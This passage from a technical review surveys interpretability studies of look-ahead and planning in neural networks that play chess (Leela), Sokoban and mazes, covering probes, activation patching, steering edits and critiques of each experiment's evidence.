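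It is less clear whether the network also has a general way of working out consequences. The experiment on the heads for different pieces is the best evidence that it does, because the same heads apply a rook's movements to a square that the rook has not reached. A collection of separate patterns would not obviously need such heads. But Jenner and colleagues think the heads also serve simpler purposes, and their paper does not describe the full algorithm. In the discussion of a forum post titled *Evidence against Learned Search* (2024), one participant declined to classify Leela as doing either pattern recognition or reasoning, and defended only a claim about the structure of its computation. That seems the right claim to defend, since there is no sharp boundary between a large enough set of flexible patterns and a calculation.

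The selection of puzzles also limits the result. Keeping only solved puzzles is reasonable for showing that look-ahead exists, because the researchers have to know which line to look for. But a sample chosen this way cannot show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary play, or what happens when look-ahead and the final move disagree.

The selection also favoured sacrifices. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move in 83 per cent of the chosen puzzles, compared with 47 per cent of the original collection, usually because it captures the piece that has just moved there. When Jenner and colleagues analysed the remaining 17 per cent separately, almost all the effects were weaker. For L12H12 the main comparison was reversed, with the single weight mattering less than the other 4,095 together. The evidence for this pathway therefore comes mainly from positions in which the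 player gives up a piece and the opponent takes it.

The probe's 92 per cent score also depends on how the puzzles were selected. Leela solves all of them and the replies are nearly forced, so the third move is unusually predictable. The probe's low score on the untrained network shows that it did not solve the puzzles by itself. It would have been useful to know how often the probe also points to tempting follow-ups that do not work.

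### Longer lines and rival lines

The experiments so far followed only one line in each puzzle, which is not enough to show search. Leela's network could represent the rook's mate on h4 and raise the score of the knight's move without representing what would follow from any other first move. The researchers acknowledge this, which is why they call their finding look-ahead rather than search.

Patching the target square of the second move, the opponent's reply, had no comparable effect, even in puzzles where it differed from the target of the first move. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious to matter, or that hiding the opponent's best reply does not make the player's move look any worse. The second explanation is plausible, but if it is right, the experiment could not have detected a network that considers its opponent's defences.

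Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined both how long a line of moves the network considers and how many lines it considers. He sorted puzzles by which moves land on the same square. In the knight puzzle, the first two moves land on g6 and the third lands elsewhere. Patching the target square of the player's later move had the largest effect in puzzles of this kind, where the opponent has just captured on the square the player moved to. The effect was smaller when all three moves went to different squares, and smallest when the player moved to the square the opponent had just occupied, as in a recapture.

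The ordering found for the third move also held for the fifth, and roughly for the seventh. L12H12 could also carry information from the fifth move directly back to the first. This suggests that the network reuses one mechanism at different depths, which fits a general procedure better than separately memorised combinations. However, L12H12 mattered more when the line ended in checkmate, while another head in the same layer mattered more when it did not. In three-move puzzles without a capture on the first square, no single head had much effect.

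Cruz reports look-ahead up to the seventh move, six turns after the one the network is choosing, but the evidence for that move is thin. Patching its target had a small effect, and a probe for it did only slightly better than on a network with random weights. The evidence for the fifth move is better, though the effect of patching its target ranged from strong to almost nothing, depending on the type of puzzle. Probes could also read the opponent's moves, with high accuracy for the second move. The network therefore encodes these moves, but patching their squares did little, so there is no clear evidence that it uses them.

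To test rival lines, Cruz needed positions in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30 per cent and predicted the continuation of each line confidently. Neither line could include checkmate, and the first and third moves of both lines had to have different target squares. Only about 600 of some four million puzzles qualified. He then patched the squares of one line and measured the probability of the other. If line A began with a rook move and line B with a bishop move, for example, patching the target square of B's *third* move often made the network more likely to play the rook move.

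This is the best evidence that Leela's network represents more than one future at a time, but it is weaker evidence that the network compares them. The probabilities of all the moves must add up to 1, so anything that lowers the bishop move's score raises the rook move's probability. If both moves have a probability of 50 per cent and the bishop move's score falls by 1, the rook move rises to 73 per cent even though its own score is unchanged. Two separate look-aheads, each supporting its own first move, would therefore produce Cruz's result. His analysis of L12H12 is consistent with this, since the head seemed to carry information back along each line separately.

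One test for an internal comparison would be to improve the outcome of line B. A part of the network that compares the two lines should respond before their moves compete for probability in the final output. Cruz did find links between lines in a few puzzles that he built by hand, each with two ways to force checkmate. In these puzzles, L12H12 connected the third move of one line with the first move of the other. But the positions are very unusual, and Leela sometimes chose neither mate. Cruz concludes that he cannot tell definitively whether the behaviour is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

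### Solutions that disappear before the output

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025, revised 2026) found many puzzles in which the same Leela network fails to play a forced mate that it appears to have detected. They read out the move the network would have chosen at each layer by setting the contributions of all later layers to zero and passing the result to the part of the network that scores moves. The readings make sense as chess, because the rating of a player that uses them rises from 351 at the input to 1,670 at the second-to-last layer and 2,268 at the output.

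The correct move often ranked first at an earlier layer and then fell in rank. To study these cases, Sandmann and colleagues used much the same difficulty tests as before, but selected puzzles that the network solved at an intermediate layer and failed at the output. They also required Leela to assign each later winning move a probability of more than 50 per cent once the correct first move had been played. They found 8,648 such puzzles, which they call forgotten, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. In 87.3 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice. Leela usually ranked a quiet move, one without a capture or check, first instead.

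In one example, Black can force checkmate in two by capturing on f1 with the queen. The table gives the probability, in per cent, of this move and of the two moves Leela finally preferred. Layers are numbered from 0, so layer 13 is the second-to-last.

| Move | Layer 0 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes on f1 (forces mate) | 45.7 | 60.3 | 88.3 | 30.6 | 5.8 |
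| Queen to c8 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 37.0 |
| Queen to d7 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 7.4 | 24.7 |

In the first column, the capture already leads after the first layer, where the network favours captures in general, so a correct move can rank first without any look-ahead. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the earlier experiments on the forgotten puzzles. Patching the target of the third move again had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers. A probe found the third move in up to 79 per cent of forgotten puzzles, compared with 90 per cent of solved ones. In the example, cutting the single weight in L12H12 lowered the probability of the winning capture from 5.8 per cent to 1.0 per cent. The look-ahead still supported the capture in the final output, but too weakly to make it the network's top choice.

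The researchers tested how often look-ahead produced the solution that the network later dropped. They counted look-ahead as present if patching the third move's target had a larger effect than 95 per cent of patches to random squares. This was true of 85.9 per cent of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles they could test. They then took the 2,068 of these in which the correct move still ranked first at the second-to-last layer, and cut the weight in L12H12. The correct move lost first place in 29.9 per cent of them, compared with 9.8 per cent when they cut all the head's other weights instead. Cutting the corresponding weight in a second head as well raised the figure to 44.4 per cent.

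These figures are lower bounds, because information about the third move can reach the first by other paths. Look-ahead works much as usual in the forgotten puzzles, and in a substantial share of them it made the right move the network's top choice before the last layer displaced it. The figures do not show, however, that look-ahead was necessary in most of these puzzles.

### A preference for safe play

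Sandmann and colleagues measured what each layer favours using evaluation terms from an old version of the chess program Stockfish, such as king safety and the opponent's threats. They calculated how much each layer's preferred moves would change each term on average. Early and middle layers favoured attacking moves. Later layers gave increasing weight to protecting the king and reducing the opponent's threats, which may explain why quiet moves replaced the solutions.

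They then edited this preference. Using 10,000 positions from ordinary games, they found the direction in the activations that most increases the network's tendency to reduce the opponent's threats. At layer 13, they subtracted a vector in this direction from the activations on every square. They chose the strength of the edit on a general set of 10,000 puzzles, where the share solved rose from 88.6 to 92.5 per cent. The edited network solved 519 puzzles that the original had failed, and failed 129 that the original had solved. It also recovered the solutions to 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles outside that set. The improvement on the general set was well above what random directions achieved.

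The result supports the idea that a preference for safe play overrides the solutions, but the 71.7 per cent figure does not measure how many solutions look-ahead had found. With the same edit, the network also solved 34.4 per cent of the puzzles in the general set that it had not solved at *any* layer, so in those cases the edit must have done more than uncover a suppressed answer. A simple possible explanation is that the edit favours forcing moves, which tend to be correct in chess puzzles. In 98.3 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice.

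Sandmann and colleagues tested this possibility by measuring how well each Stockfish term distinguishes such moves from others. Terms that distinguished them better also tended to work better for steering, with a correlation of 0.45 on the forgotten puzzles. But three of the four terms related to safety, including the opponent's threats, worked better than this relationship predicted. When the researchers made a similar edit at layer 2, about three quarters of the gain in the recovered puzzles still arose in the final layer, so the edit seems to work largely by weakening the override there. It probably also makes the network more willing to attack.

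The network was trained to match the engine's search, which favours the correct move in nearly all the forgotten puzzles, so the training targets are unlikely to explain why the network prefers the safe move. When the researchers ran the search on each puzzle with the settings used for training, the correct move received 93.1 per cent of visits on average and the most visits in 99.4 per cent of puzzles. Had these positions appeared in training, the network would have learned to play the solution. They were probably absent, and the network applied a preference that works well in other positions.

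The last layer makes some mistakes, but it also corrects many. On the puzzles that Leela solves, the second-to-last layer ranks the right move first only 76.7 per cent of the time. Removing the last layer would make Leela a much weaker player.

### A line that influences the move without deciding it

In the f1 example, cutting the path from the third move changes the probability of the first, so the future move affects the network's output. But Leela moves its queen to c8 with or without that path. If researchers measured only changes in probability, they would detect look-ahead in both the solved and the forgotten puzzles, although it leads to the winning move only in the solved ones. To support a claim about what the network does, they also need to check how often the represented line determines the chosen move and what can outweigh it.

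Besides move probabilities, Leela's network predicts the result of the game, and these predictions show how incomplete its evaluation of future moves can be. On the forgotten puzzles, it gave the player an average winning chance of 21.6 per cent. When Sandmann and colleagues played the correct move and gave the network the new board, the average was 75.6 per cent. The network could often recognise the value of the position after the move, but its evaluation of the earlier board, made in a single pass, did not reflect that value.

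The complete engine makes up for this outside the network. It tries a move, uses the network to evaluate the resulting position, and then uses that evaluation to update its estimate of the move that led there. The policy network alone, by definition, solved none of the forgotten puzzles. The complete engine played the correct first move in 53.7 per cent of them with a budget of eight positions, 92.0 per cent with 128, and 99.1 per cent with 2,048.

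## Sokoban: editing and tracing an internal plan

Leela's policy network has a single pass to look ahead, and it starts afresh on every board. An agent with memory could keep working on an unfinished plan from one move to the next. The best-studied agent of this kind plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can push only one box at a time and cannot pull. A box pushed into a corner can't be moved out, so a single careless push can make a level unsolvable. The standard levels have four boxes, four targets and a playable area of 8 × 8 squares.

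### An agent without a built-in model

Guez and colleagues designed the agent's network, called the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). The version that later researchers studied most has three layers. Each layer holds a grid of activations laid out like the board, with 32 per square, and these persist from one move to the next. A layer updates each square's activations using those of the square and its eight neighbours, and applies the same small grid of weights, called a kernel, at every position. Before each move, the network runs the three layers in order three times. Each pass through the layers is called a tick.

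In training, the agent receives rewards for pushing boxes onto targets and finishing the level, and a small penalty for each move. Researchers call it model-free because it is given neither a transition model nor a search procedure. It still rivalled systems with explicit planning procedures and could solve levels with more boxes than it had seen in training. It did better when forced to stand still before its first move, in pauses that later papers call thinking steps.

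In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own copy of the agent and found that six thinking steps raised its success rate on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7 points. The benefit shrank slightly beyond 16 steps. The agent must therefore do something useful while the board stays the same, which counts against a simple reflex. It may be planning, but a network that moves information by about a square per update may also need several ticks just to connect facts from opposite sides of the board, whether or not it plans.

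### Reading a route from single squares

Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent would store its plan square by square. They gave every square one label for the direction of the agent's next step onto it and another for the direction of the next push that moves a box off it. A label was "never" if no such step or push followed. Because the labels describe what the agent goes on to do, they could be filled in only after the agent had finished the level.

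They then trained linear probes that received only the 32 numbers on one square. They scored each probe with F1, which combines the share of its predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds. Because "never" is by far the most common of the five possible labels, a probe could look accurate by predicting it everywhere, so they averaged the score over the labels. For box pushes, the average in the second layer was about 0.93, compared with 0.25 for a probe that received the square's contents on the real board.

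The second figure is easy to beat, since the contents of one square reveal little about the future. The probe's size is better evidence, because with 160 weights and a view of one square it cannot work out a route across the warehouse, so the network must have done so. Letting the probe also see the eight neighbouring squares raised its score on the real board to about 0.52 but barely changed its score on the activations, so the network seems to store each arrow on the square it belongs to.

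Each box's arrows form a sequence of possible future pushes, so they count as a plan for that box. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that a full plan would also need the order of the boxes and the agent's walks between them. Bush and colleagues also trained probes to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead, this time from a layer's entire grid. These much larger probes did only slightly better than probes on the raw board, so the network represents where it will push boxes more clearly than when it will push them.

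### What the agent does with extra time

If thinking steps help because the agent is planning, its internal plan should change while it stands still. Bush and colleagues held the agent in place for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and applied their probes after each tick. The arrows predicted the agent's later behaviour increasingly well. On its own, this shows only that the plan approaches the route the agent will take, even if that route is bad.

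A test with corridors links the extra ticks to better choices. Each level had a box beside a target at the mouth of a dead-end corridor, and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target would block the corridor. To avoid this, the agent has to account for what lies at the far end, which should take longer in a longer corridor. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no thinking steps when the corridor was two squares long, two when it was ten squares long, and three when it was 14. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the arrows spread back from the far end, and the first push changes once the arrows reach the entrance.

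Taufeeque and colleagues found that the agent also sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step incurs a penalty. They recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium-difficulty levels. Most began within the first five moves, when a wrong push can still make the level unsolvable. They suspected that the agent was delaying irreversible moves until it had a better plan.

Several results support this. On hard levels, the box arrows had an F1 score of 51 per cent at the start of a cycle, against 68 per cent at the same point in levels without one. The score rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles and 0.60 at other times. When the researchers first made the agent stand still for six steps, about three quarters of the early cycles disappeared. They also replaced individual cycles with pauses of the same length. In at least 60 per cent of levels, the agent then followed the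 same path for the next 30 steps or more, so it had gained little from the walking itself.

In another experiment, they trained agents that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller the penalty for standing still, the more these agents did it instead of circling, but the total time they spent standing still or circling stayed roughly constant. Training therefore seems to favour the delay. This doesn't require the network to represent that it needs more time, and a probe for whether the agent was in a cycle performed poorly.

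The results from giving the network extra time are strong evidence that its plan develops over several ticks and that acting too early causes mistakes. They are weaker evidence about how it plans. The number of thinking steps a level required was only weakly related to the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. The agent may search differently from A*, or it may repeatedly repair a single plan.

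### Sending the agent the long way round

To test whether the agent uses its arrows, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route to the same goal. The agent normally takes the short one. In half of the levels the routes were for the agent itself, and in the other half they were for a box. For each edit, the researchers added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long route. They counted the edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

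They tried this on 200 levels of each type and repeated it with five sets of probe vectors. For comparison, they used five sets of random vectors of similar size. The table gives the average success rate in per cent, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Route and vectors | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, probe vectors | 94.6 (0.5) | 90.1 (1.9) | 98.8 (0.0) |
| Agent, random vectors | 33.7 (32.7) | 29.8 (36.8) | 27.8 (37.9) |
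| Box, probe vectors | 56.2 (1.4) | 72.7 (1.1) | 80.6 (2.4) |
| Box, random vectors | 31.5 (13.9) | 30.9 (25.8) | 4.1 (5.4) |

The probe vectors did better than the random vectors everywhere, but the random vectors' scores vary so much that their averages are a poor guide. For agent routes in layer 3, the five random scores have an average of 27.8% and a standard deviation of 37.9%, so at least one random vector must have sent the agent the long way round in more than two thirds of levels. This is probably because almost any large disturbance on the short route can make the agent avoid it. The box result in layer 3 is more convincing because the random vectors almost always failed.

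The researchers also tried editing only the long route. Success fell, but much less for boxes than for the agent's own walk. An arrow on a box's first square was therefore often enough to change its route, and blocking the short route cannot explain those cases. In the examples shown, the network extended the planted arrow into a plan, as the probe afterwards decoded a connected long route from the activations, including squares that nobody had edited.

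A third set of levels used the corridor trap again. Without thinking steps, the agent failed all 200. Bush and colleagues then planted an arrow for the agent's step into the corridor, without editing the plan for the box at the entrance. In layer 2, this often made the agent push the box aside and solve the level. Planting an arrow for the box in layer 2 worked no better than random vectors, but in layer 3 the box arrow worked much better than the agent arrow. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects a conflict between the agent's route and the box's route, either in layer 2 or between layers 2 and 3, and then changes the box's route. If so, the edit affected both the plan and a comparison between its parts.

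All these levels were simple and made for the purpose. Taufeeque and colleagues tested edits on standard hard levels, using about 24,000 cases. Their work is not wholly independent, since they adapted the probes and the two papers share an author, but they used a separately trained network and a more precise edit. If h is the list of activations and p the probe's weights for the desired direction, they set

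h′ = h + [max(0, α − h · p) / (p · p)] p

This raises the probe's reading to α if it was lower and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The researchers also reset the readings for the other directions to zero.

Edits to a single box arrow changed the push as intended in 49.3 per cent of cases. The figure rose to 82.5 per cent when an edit counted as successful if any of the three alternative directions worked without leading to an obvious deadlock. Edits to the agent's arrows succeeded in only 7.1 per cent of cases, or 20.7 per cent by the looser criterion. The 98.8 per cent on handmade levels is much higher, but it comes from a different test, in which Bush and colleagues edited several squares at every step and offered the agent a complete alternative route. On a hard level, the agent's walk depends mostly on where the boxes have to go, and changing one of the agent's own arrows doesn't change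 that.

When the researchers stopped editing, the network usually abandoned the bad plan and returned to a better route. It also seemed to resist pushes that would trap a box. The network may be evaluating the planted push and rejecting it, or activations on other squares may still contain the old plan, which Taufeeque and colleagues consider a possible cause of the failed edits.

### A network without memory

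Both teams also examined a ResNet, a network that passes each board once through a long series of layers and keeps no information between moves, so any plan has to form within one pass. Because the network cannot benefit from thinking steps, a lack of benefit is not evidence for or against planning.

Bush and colleagues trained a ResNet with 24 blocks. Their box probes improved until about the tenth block and their agent probes until about the sixteenth, which suggests that the network works out the boxes' routes first. Adding probe vectors redirected both the agent and the boxes. This worked best in the first block, even though probes were more accurate in later blocks, because an early edit leaves more blocks to develop the new route. Bush and colleagues regard these results as preliminary evidence that the ResNet plans, in a similar way to the DRC.

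Taufeeque and colleagues reached a narrower conclusion about their own nine-block ResNet. A probe on all the blocks together predicted box pushes with an F1 score of 84.5 per cent, and the plan improved through the early and middle blocks. The plan did not improve over successive moves, which is expected because the network starts afresh at each move. They conclude that the ResNet represents a plan but lacks the DRC's refinement over time and its pacing. They describe the plan as causal, but they report only probes for this network. The evidence that a ResNet uses its plan comes from Bush and colleagues' edits to a different ResNet. Together, the results suggest that memory is useful for such plans but not essential.

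### How the network draws a path

Four of the same researchers later traced how the DRC builds its arrows. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that they could read the plan without probes. Each of the 32 numbers on a square belongs to a channel, which holds one number for every square of the board. The researchers labelled 59 of the 96 channels across the three layers as path channels. A high number in a "box right" channel means a box on that square will be pushed right. Some channels hold moves up to about ten steps ahead and others hold later ones, so the network can store two different pushes from the same square for different times.

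A small made-up warehouse shows how the network fills these channels. Rows are numbered from the top, and blank squares are open floor.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | | | | |
| 2 | | box | | | wall |
| 3 | | | wall | wall | |
| 4 | | | | target | |

The box can reach the target by going down twice and right twice. Going right first leads to a dead end on D2. The network has to find the route that works and reject the other.

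First, kernels that respond to the board image start short pieces of path. They produce positive values for "right" and "down" at the box's square, B2, and for "right" at C4, because pushing the box right from C4 would land it on the target.

Other kernels then extend these pieces in both directions. A forward kernel extends "right" from B2 to C2, where the box would arrive, and then to D2. The corresponding kernel in the "down" channel extends the path from B2 to B3. A backward kernel extends "right" from C4 to B4, the square from which a box would have to come. Weaker kernels handle turns, and one of them joins "down" on B3 to "right" on B4, which completes a path between the box and the target.

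The path along row 2 runs into the wall on E2. Walls put negative values into the path channels, and the kernels that extend a path also spread these negative values back along it, from E2 to D2, C2 and B2. The same weights that build a path can therefore erase it. Near a target, negative values also stop the path from running past its end.

Channels for different directions reduce one another's values on the same square, so "right" and "down" compete on B2. For example, if "right" starts at 0.6 and "down" at 0.5, and each then loses half the other's value, "right" ends up higher without the wall, at 0.35 to 0.2. With the wall, the negative value from the dead end might already have lowered "right" to 0.2. Then "down" falls only to 0.4, while "right" drops to −0.05. The real network uses more complicated arithmetic, but there too, what happens at the end of a path changes the choice at its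 start.

The network must still turn the box's route into a move. Agent channels copy the route, shifted one square to where the agent must stand to push, and extend a path from the agent to that point. For the first push, the agent has to reach B1. Separate channels pick out the move on the agent's current square and pass it to the output. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar channels and extension kernels in four more networks that they trained from different starting weights. They also found competition between directions in most of those four.

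### Breaking and strengthening the mechanism

To test their labels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what a group of channels had stored from earlier steps, but let the network recompute those channels from the current board. Erasing the stored contents of the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. Because the path group is larger, they also tested a random 37 of the path channels, which lowered the solve rate by 41.3 per cent. Group size therefore explains only part of the gap. The network depends heavily on what the path channels have stored, but this ablation cannot show that it uses the contents as a route.

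Directly editing the box channels made the agent take an alternative action that the researchers chose in 86.3 per cent of cases, slightly more often than the earlier probe edits did. Directly editing the channels that hold the next move did so in 99.7 per cent of cases. This second result is weaker evidence of planning, despite the higher success rate, because those channels lie just before the output and would exist even in an agent that acted purely by reflex.

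The researchers also tested the negative values. In one large level, the network extended a path backward from the target in the wrong direction until it reached a wall, then withdrew it and found the right route. When the researchers made the negative values at that wall positive, the network no longer withdrew the path, and its plan ran straight through the wall. They repeated the edit on cases from 512 levels in which part of a plan had suddenly faded next to a negative square. The edit prevented the fading in 85.1 per cent of cases in the channels for distant moves and 48.9 per cent in the channels for near ones. The lower figure fits their account, since competition between directions also produces negative values in the near channels.

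To study competition between paths, the researchers built a level with two equally good ones. Normally the network's representation of one path soon suppresses its representation of the other. When the researchers removed the kernels that connect the two directions, both representations remained active.

The mechanism also explained a failure on large boards. The network had trained on boards of 10 × 10 squares, including the outer walls, and its path values faded over longer distances. To test it on a winding level of 40 × 40 squares, the researchers replaced its final layers, which accept only the original size, with a small probe for the next action. The plan stopped after 10 to 15 squares, and the agent failed. When the researchers multiplied the kernels that update the network's memory by 1.2, the path persisted and the agent solved the level.

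This is an impressive use of the explanation, but it isn't a precise test of the path kernels, because the edit strengthened many connections at once. Strengthening only the kernels of the path channels worked less well. The amount of strengthening also mattered. The paper's main text gives a factor of 1.4, but its detailed results show a plan on a 40 × 40 board stuck in a loop at that setting.

### How much of a transition model?

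An extension kernel links a box's square to the next square in the direction of a push, which encodes the rule that a push moves a box one square. The negative values encode the rule that a box cannot enter a wall. The network learned these rules without being given them, and it applies them to pushes that have not happened yet. This goes beyond Othello-GPT, where the edits tested the effects of moves already in the input. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the kernels as part of a learned transition model, which seems right.

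The kernels extend a route through a layout that the network mostly treats as fixed. The network gets the actual result of a move from the next image of the board. A complete transition model would instead compute the next board from the whole current board and a move. It would update the agent's position, free the square the box left, and show which other pushes had become possible or impossible.

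Some of the agent's behaviour suggests that it represents more than the kernels explain. In Bush and colleagues' examples, the agent drops a route because it could not get behind the box to push it, or because two boxes have the same target. A link from s to s + d does not capture these consequences of the rules. However, the researchers selected the examples from levels they had designed, and nobody has traced the computation behind them.

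### Forming, evaluating and following plans

There is strong evidence that the agent forms plans, the first of Bush and colleagues' three conditions for planning. Small probes and single channels both reveal connected routes many moves in advance, and the kernels explain how the routes grow. The network even formed routes from boxes to targets on boards from which the researchers had removed the agent, so those routes can hardly have been just a readout of its next few moves.

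The condition that plans influence action is also well supported, at least for boxes. Editing a route changes the agent's behavior over many moves, and the 2024 experiments found this effect on difficult levels. The agent's own arrows have less influence there, and the network can override a planted plan. The evidence therefore supports the claim that plans for boxes usually guide the agent, but not that every decoded arrow determines a move.

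Evaluation is the hardest to show. When Bush and colleagues added a wall across a planned route, the agent formed another route in all five of their examples. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the agent changed its plan in some cases but not others. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a representation of how good each candidate plan was. Probes on a whole layer predicted the network's estimate of future reward almost perfectly, but they could have done so by counting the squares on the agent's planned path. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign of separate values for competing plans and concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not search by generating several plans and picking the best.

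Taufeeque and colleagues give a more favourable reading in their 2025 paper. They compare the path values to estimates of how good an action is, because targets strengthen a path, obstacles weaken it, and the agent follows the stronger one. They also call the agent a mesa-optimiser, a network that has learned to pursue a goal through its own internal reasoning.

Their experiment shows a limit to the comparison. They planted two unfinished paths in the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other seven, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer path. When they left three squares to fill on the long path and two on the short one, the network chose the short path. The values evidently do not record length. The network normally prefers short routes because they reach the target first.

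That is weaker evidence against planning than it may appear, because breadth-first search, a textbook method, also explores outwards one step at a time and stops at the first route that connects. It would make the same mistake if someone gave the longer route a head start. A planner need not score every route, provided its procedure rejects routes that fail and reliably favours better ones.

The wall experiment is therefore the best evidence of evaluation. The network extends a possible route, detects that it would hit an obstacle, and weakens the route as a result. When researchers reverse the signal from the obstacle, the blocked route survives. The network is thus evaluating a predicted consequence, though only a simple one, namely whether a box can get through. By the definition used here, the agent plans routes for individual boxes.

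It is much less certain that the network evaluates a solution to the whole level. Taufeeque and colleagues cannot yet explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another, or why a small, seemingly irrelevant change to a level sometimes alters its choice. In one level from the 2024 study, two boxes each had a route to the same target. The agent pushed one box onto the target, pushed it off to make room for the other, and kept swapping them.

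## Mazes: editing the map and the goal

In a maze, unlike on a Sokoban board, only the traveller moves, so a network needs a map, a position and a goal to find a way through. Researchers have edited each of these separately, which makes it easier to see how the network uses them.

### A maze written as a list

In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on mazes written as sequences of symbols. The input lists the open connections between neighbouring squares in random order, with a semicolon after each, followed by the start and the target. The network then writes the route one square at a time. Each square has its own symbol, which does not indicate the square's position, so the network has to learn which squares are neighbours. The mazes have no loops, so only one route leads from start to target.

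The researchers examined two networks, nicknamed Stan and Terry, each with six layers and about 19 million weights. Stan solved 96.6 per cent of the mazes and Terry 94.3 per cent. They differ mainly in how they represent the order of the input symbols. Stan learns a separate vector for each position, while Terry encodes how far apart two symbols are.

In the first layer, three of Stan's eight attention heads and all four of Terry's copy the two squares of a connection onto the semicolon that follows it. Later layers can then read the map from the semicolons, each of which holds one connection.

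### Separating overlapping features

Some of the same researchers had already found a map in a maze network but could not show that the network used it. Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, trained four linear probes per square, one for each wall, on the activations at a single symbol, the marker that starts the route. The probes reconstructed the maze with few errors. A second network, trained only on corridors without forks, formed no clear map. In mazes with forks, 94.5 per cent of this second network's routes reached the target, but only 37.5 per cent avoided crossing walls.

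The first network's map became readable by probes at about the time its performance improved. Ivanitskiy and colleagues called this "suggestive but incomplete" evidence that the map affects behaviour. Spies and colleagues reported that edits along the probes' directions, which should have settled the question, did not work.

Spies and colleagues therefore turned to sparse autoencoders. Terry and Stan have 512 activations for each symbol but may need to represent more than 512 facts, in which case they have to store them along overlapping directions. An edit to one fact then disturbs others. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that tries to pull the facts apart, without anyone telling it which facts to look for. It rewrites the activations h as a sum

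ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

where b is a constant vector, each d is a direction, called a feature, and each f is the strength of that feature on the current input. Here n is 2,048, four times the number of activations. Training minimises

|h − ĥ|² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + … + |fₙ|)

The first term rewards an accurate copy of h. The second, weighted by λ, penalises active features, so the autoencoder learns to describe each input with only a few of them. On average, about 21 features were active at once for Terry and 28 for Stan. When the researchers replaced h with ĥ in the network, its behaviour did not change, so the features retain the information its behaviour depends on.

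To find which features represent which connection, the researchers trained decision trees, which apply a series of yes-or-no tests to feature strengths. In Terry, one feature was enough to tell whether a connection was present. Stan used two, one for the specific connection and one shared by all connections.

Spies and colleagues think this shared feature explains the failed edits. A probe finds a single direction for each connection, and in a network like Stan that direction also contains some of the shared feature, so adding it changes both the connection and the shared feature. This explanation is plausible and would be easy to test, since it predicts that edits along probe directions should work in Terry. The location of the edit may also matter, because the earlier probes read the maze from the marker at the start of the route, which could hold a copy of the map that the network does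 not use.

### Adding and removing a connection

To add a connection, Spies and colleagues raised its feature to the highest value they had seen in a sample of mazes. They did this at every semicolon, because a connection missing from the list has no semicolon of its own. To remove a connection, they set its feature to zero. They tried 200 examples for each connection and counted an edit as successful if the network then behaved as if the maze had changed.

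In Stan, adding a connection worked in 35 per cent of cases, while removing one never worked. We can learn little about Stan's map from these failures, because the removal test started with a list that was one connection too long for Stan. It had never learned vectors for positions that late in the input, so it could not solve the longer list even before the edit. Adding a connection through its feature did not lengthen the list, and the successful additions show that Stan could sometimes use a map with more connections than it could take as input.

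Terry could handle longer lists, which makes it a fairer comparison, and adding connections generally worked better than removing them there too. Spies and colleagues suggest that the network relies more on signs that a connection is present than on signs that it is absent. The edits also differed in strength, because adding wrote the connection onto every semicolon, whereas removing in effect erased it from one and left the names of both squares in the list, where later layers could read them again.

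### A whole new route

An example maze has two rows of four squares, with A1 to D1 above A2 to D2. The start is A1 and the target is D1. The open connections are A1–B1, B1–C1, A1–A2, A2–B2, B2–C2, C2–D2 and D2–D1. Going right from the start leads to a dead end at C1, so the only route runs along the bottom row: A1, A2, B2, C2, D2, D1. If researchers add the connection C1–D1 to the network's map, the shortest route on that map becomes A1, B1, C1, D1.

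A network that only checked for walls around its current square would still go down from A1, because the edit changed nothing there. To take the new route, it must turn right at the start because of an opening two squares further on, then continue to the opening and pass through it. An edit that only made the symbol for D1 more likely would not produce these steps in the right order. A whole new route is therefore better evidence than a single changed move, because it shows that the network combines the edited connection with unedited ones. The added connection also closes a loop, which never occurred in training, so the network is unlikely to have memorised what to do.

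But the network may not have worked out the route before its first step. It writes one square, adds it to the input and runs again, and the edited connection is still in its map on every run. It could choose the correct turn at A1, then calculate again from scratch at B1. The first choice must depend on the distant opening, so it involves look-ahead, but the sequence "B1, C1, D1" need not exist anywhere in the activations. Researchers could test whether it does, as they did in Sokoban, by decoding the later squares before the network writes the first one and then editing them.

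### Moving the goal

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) edited the goal and left the map unchanged. Their agent is given a picture of a maze and rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top-right corner, as if it had learned both goals.

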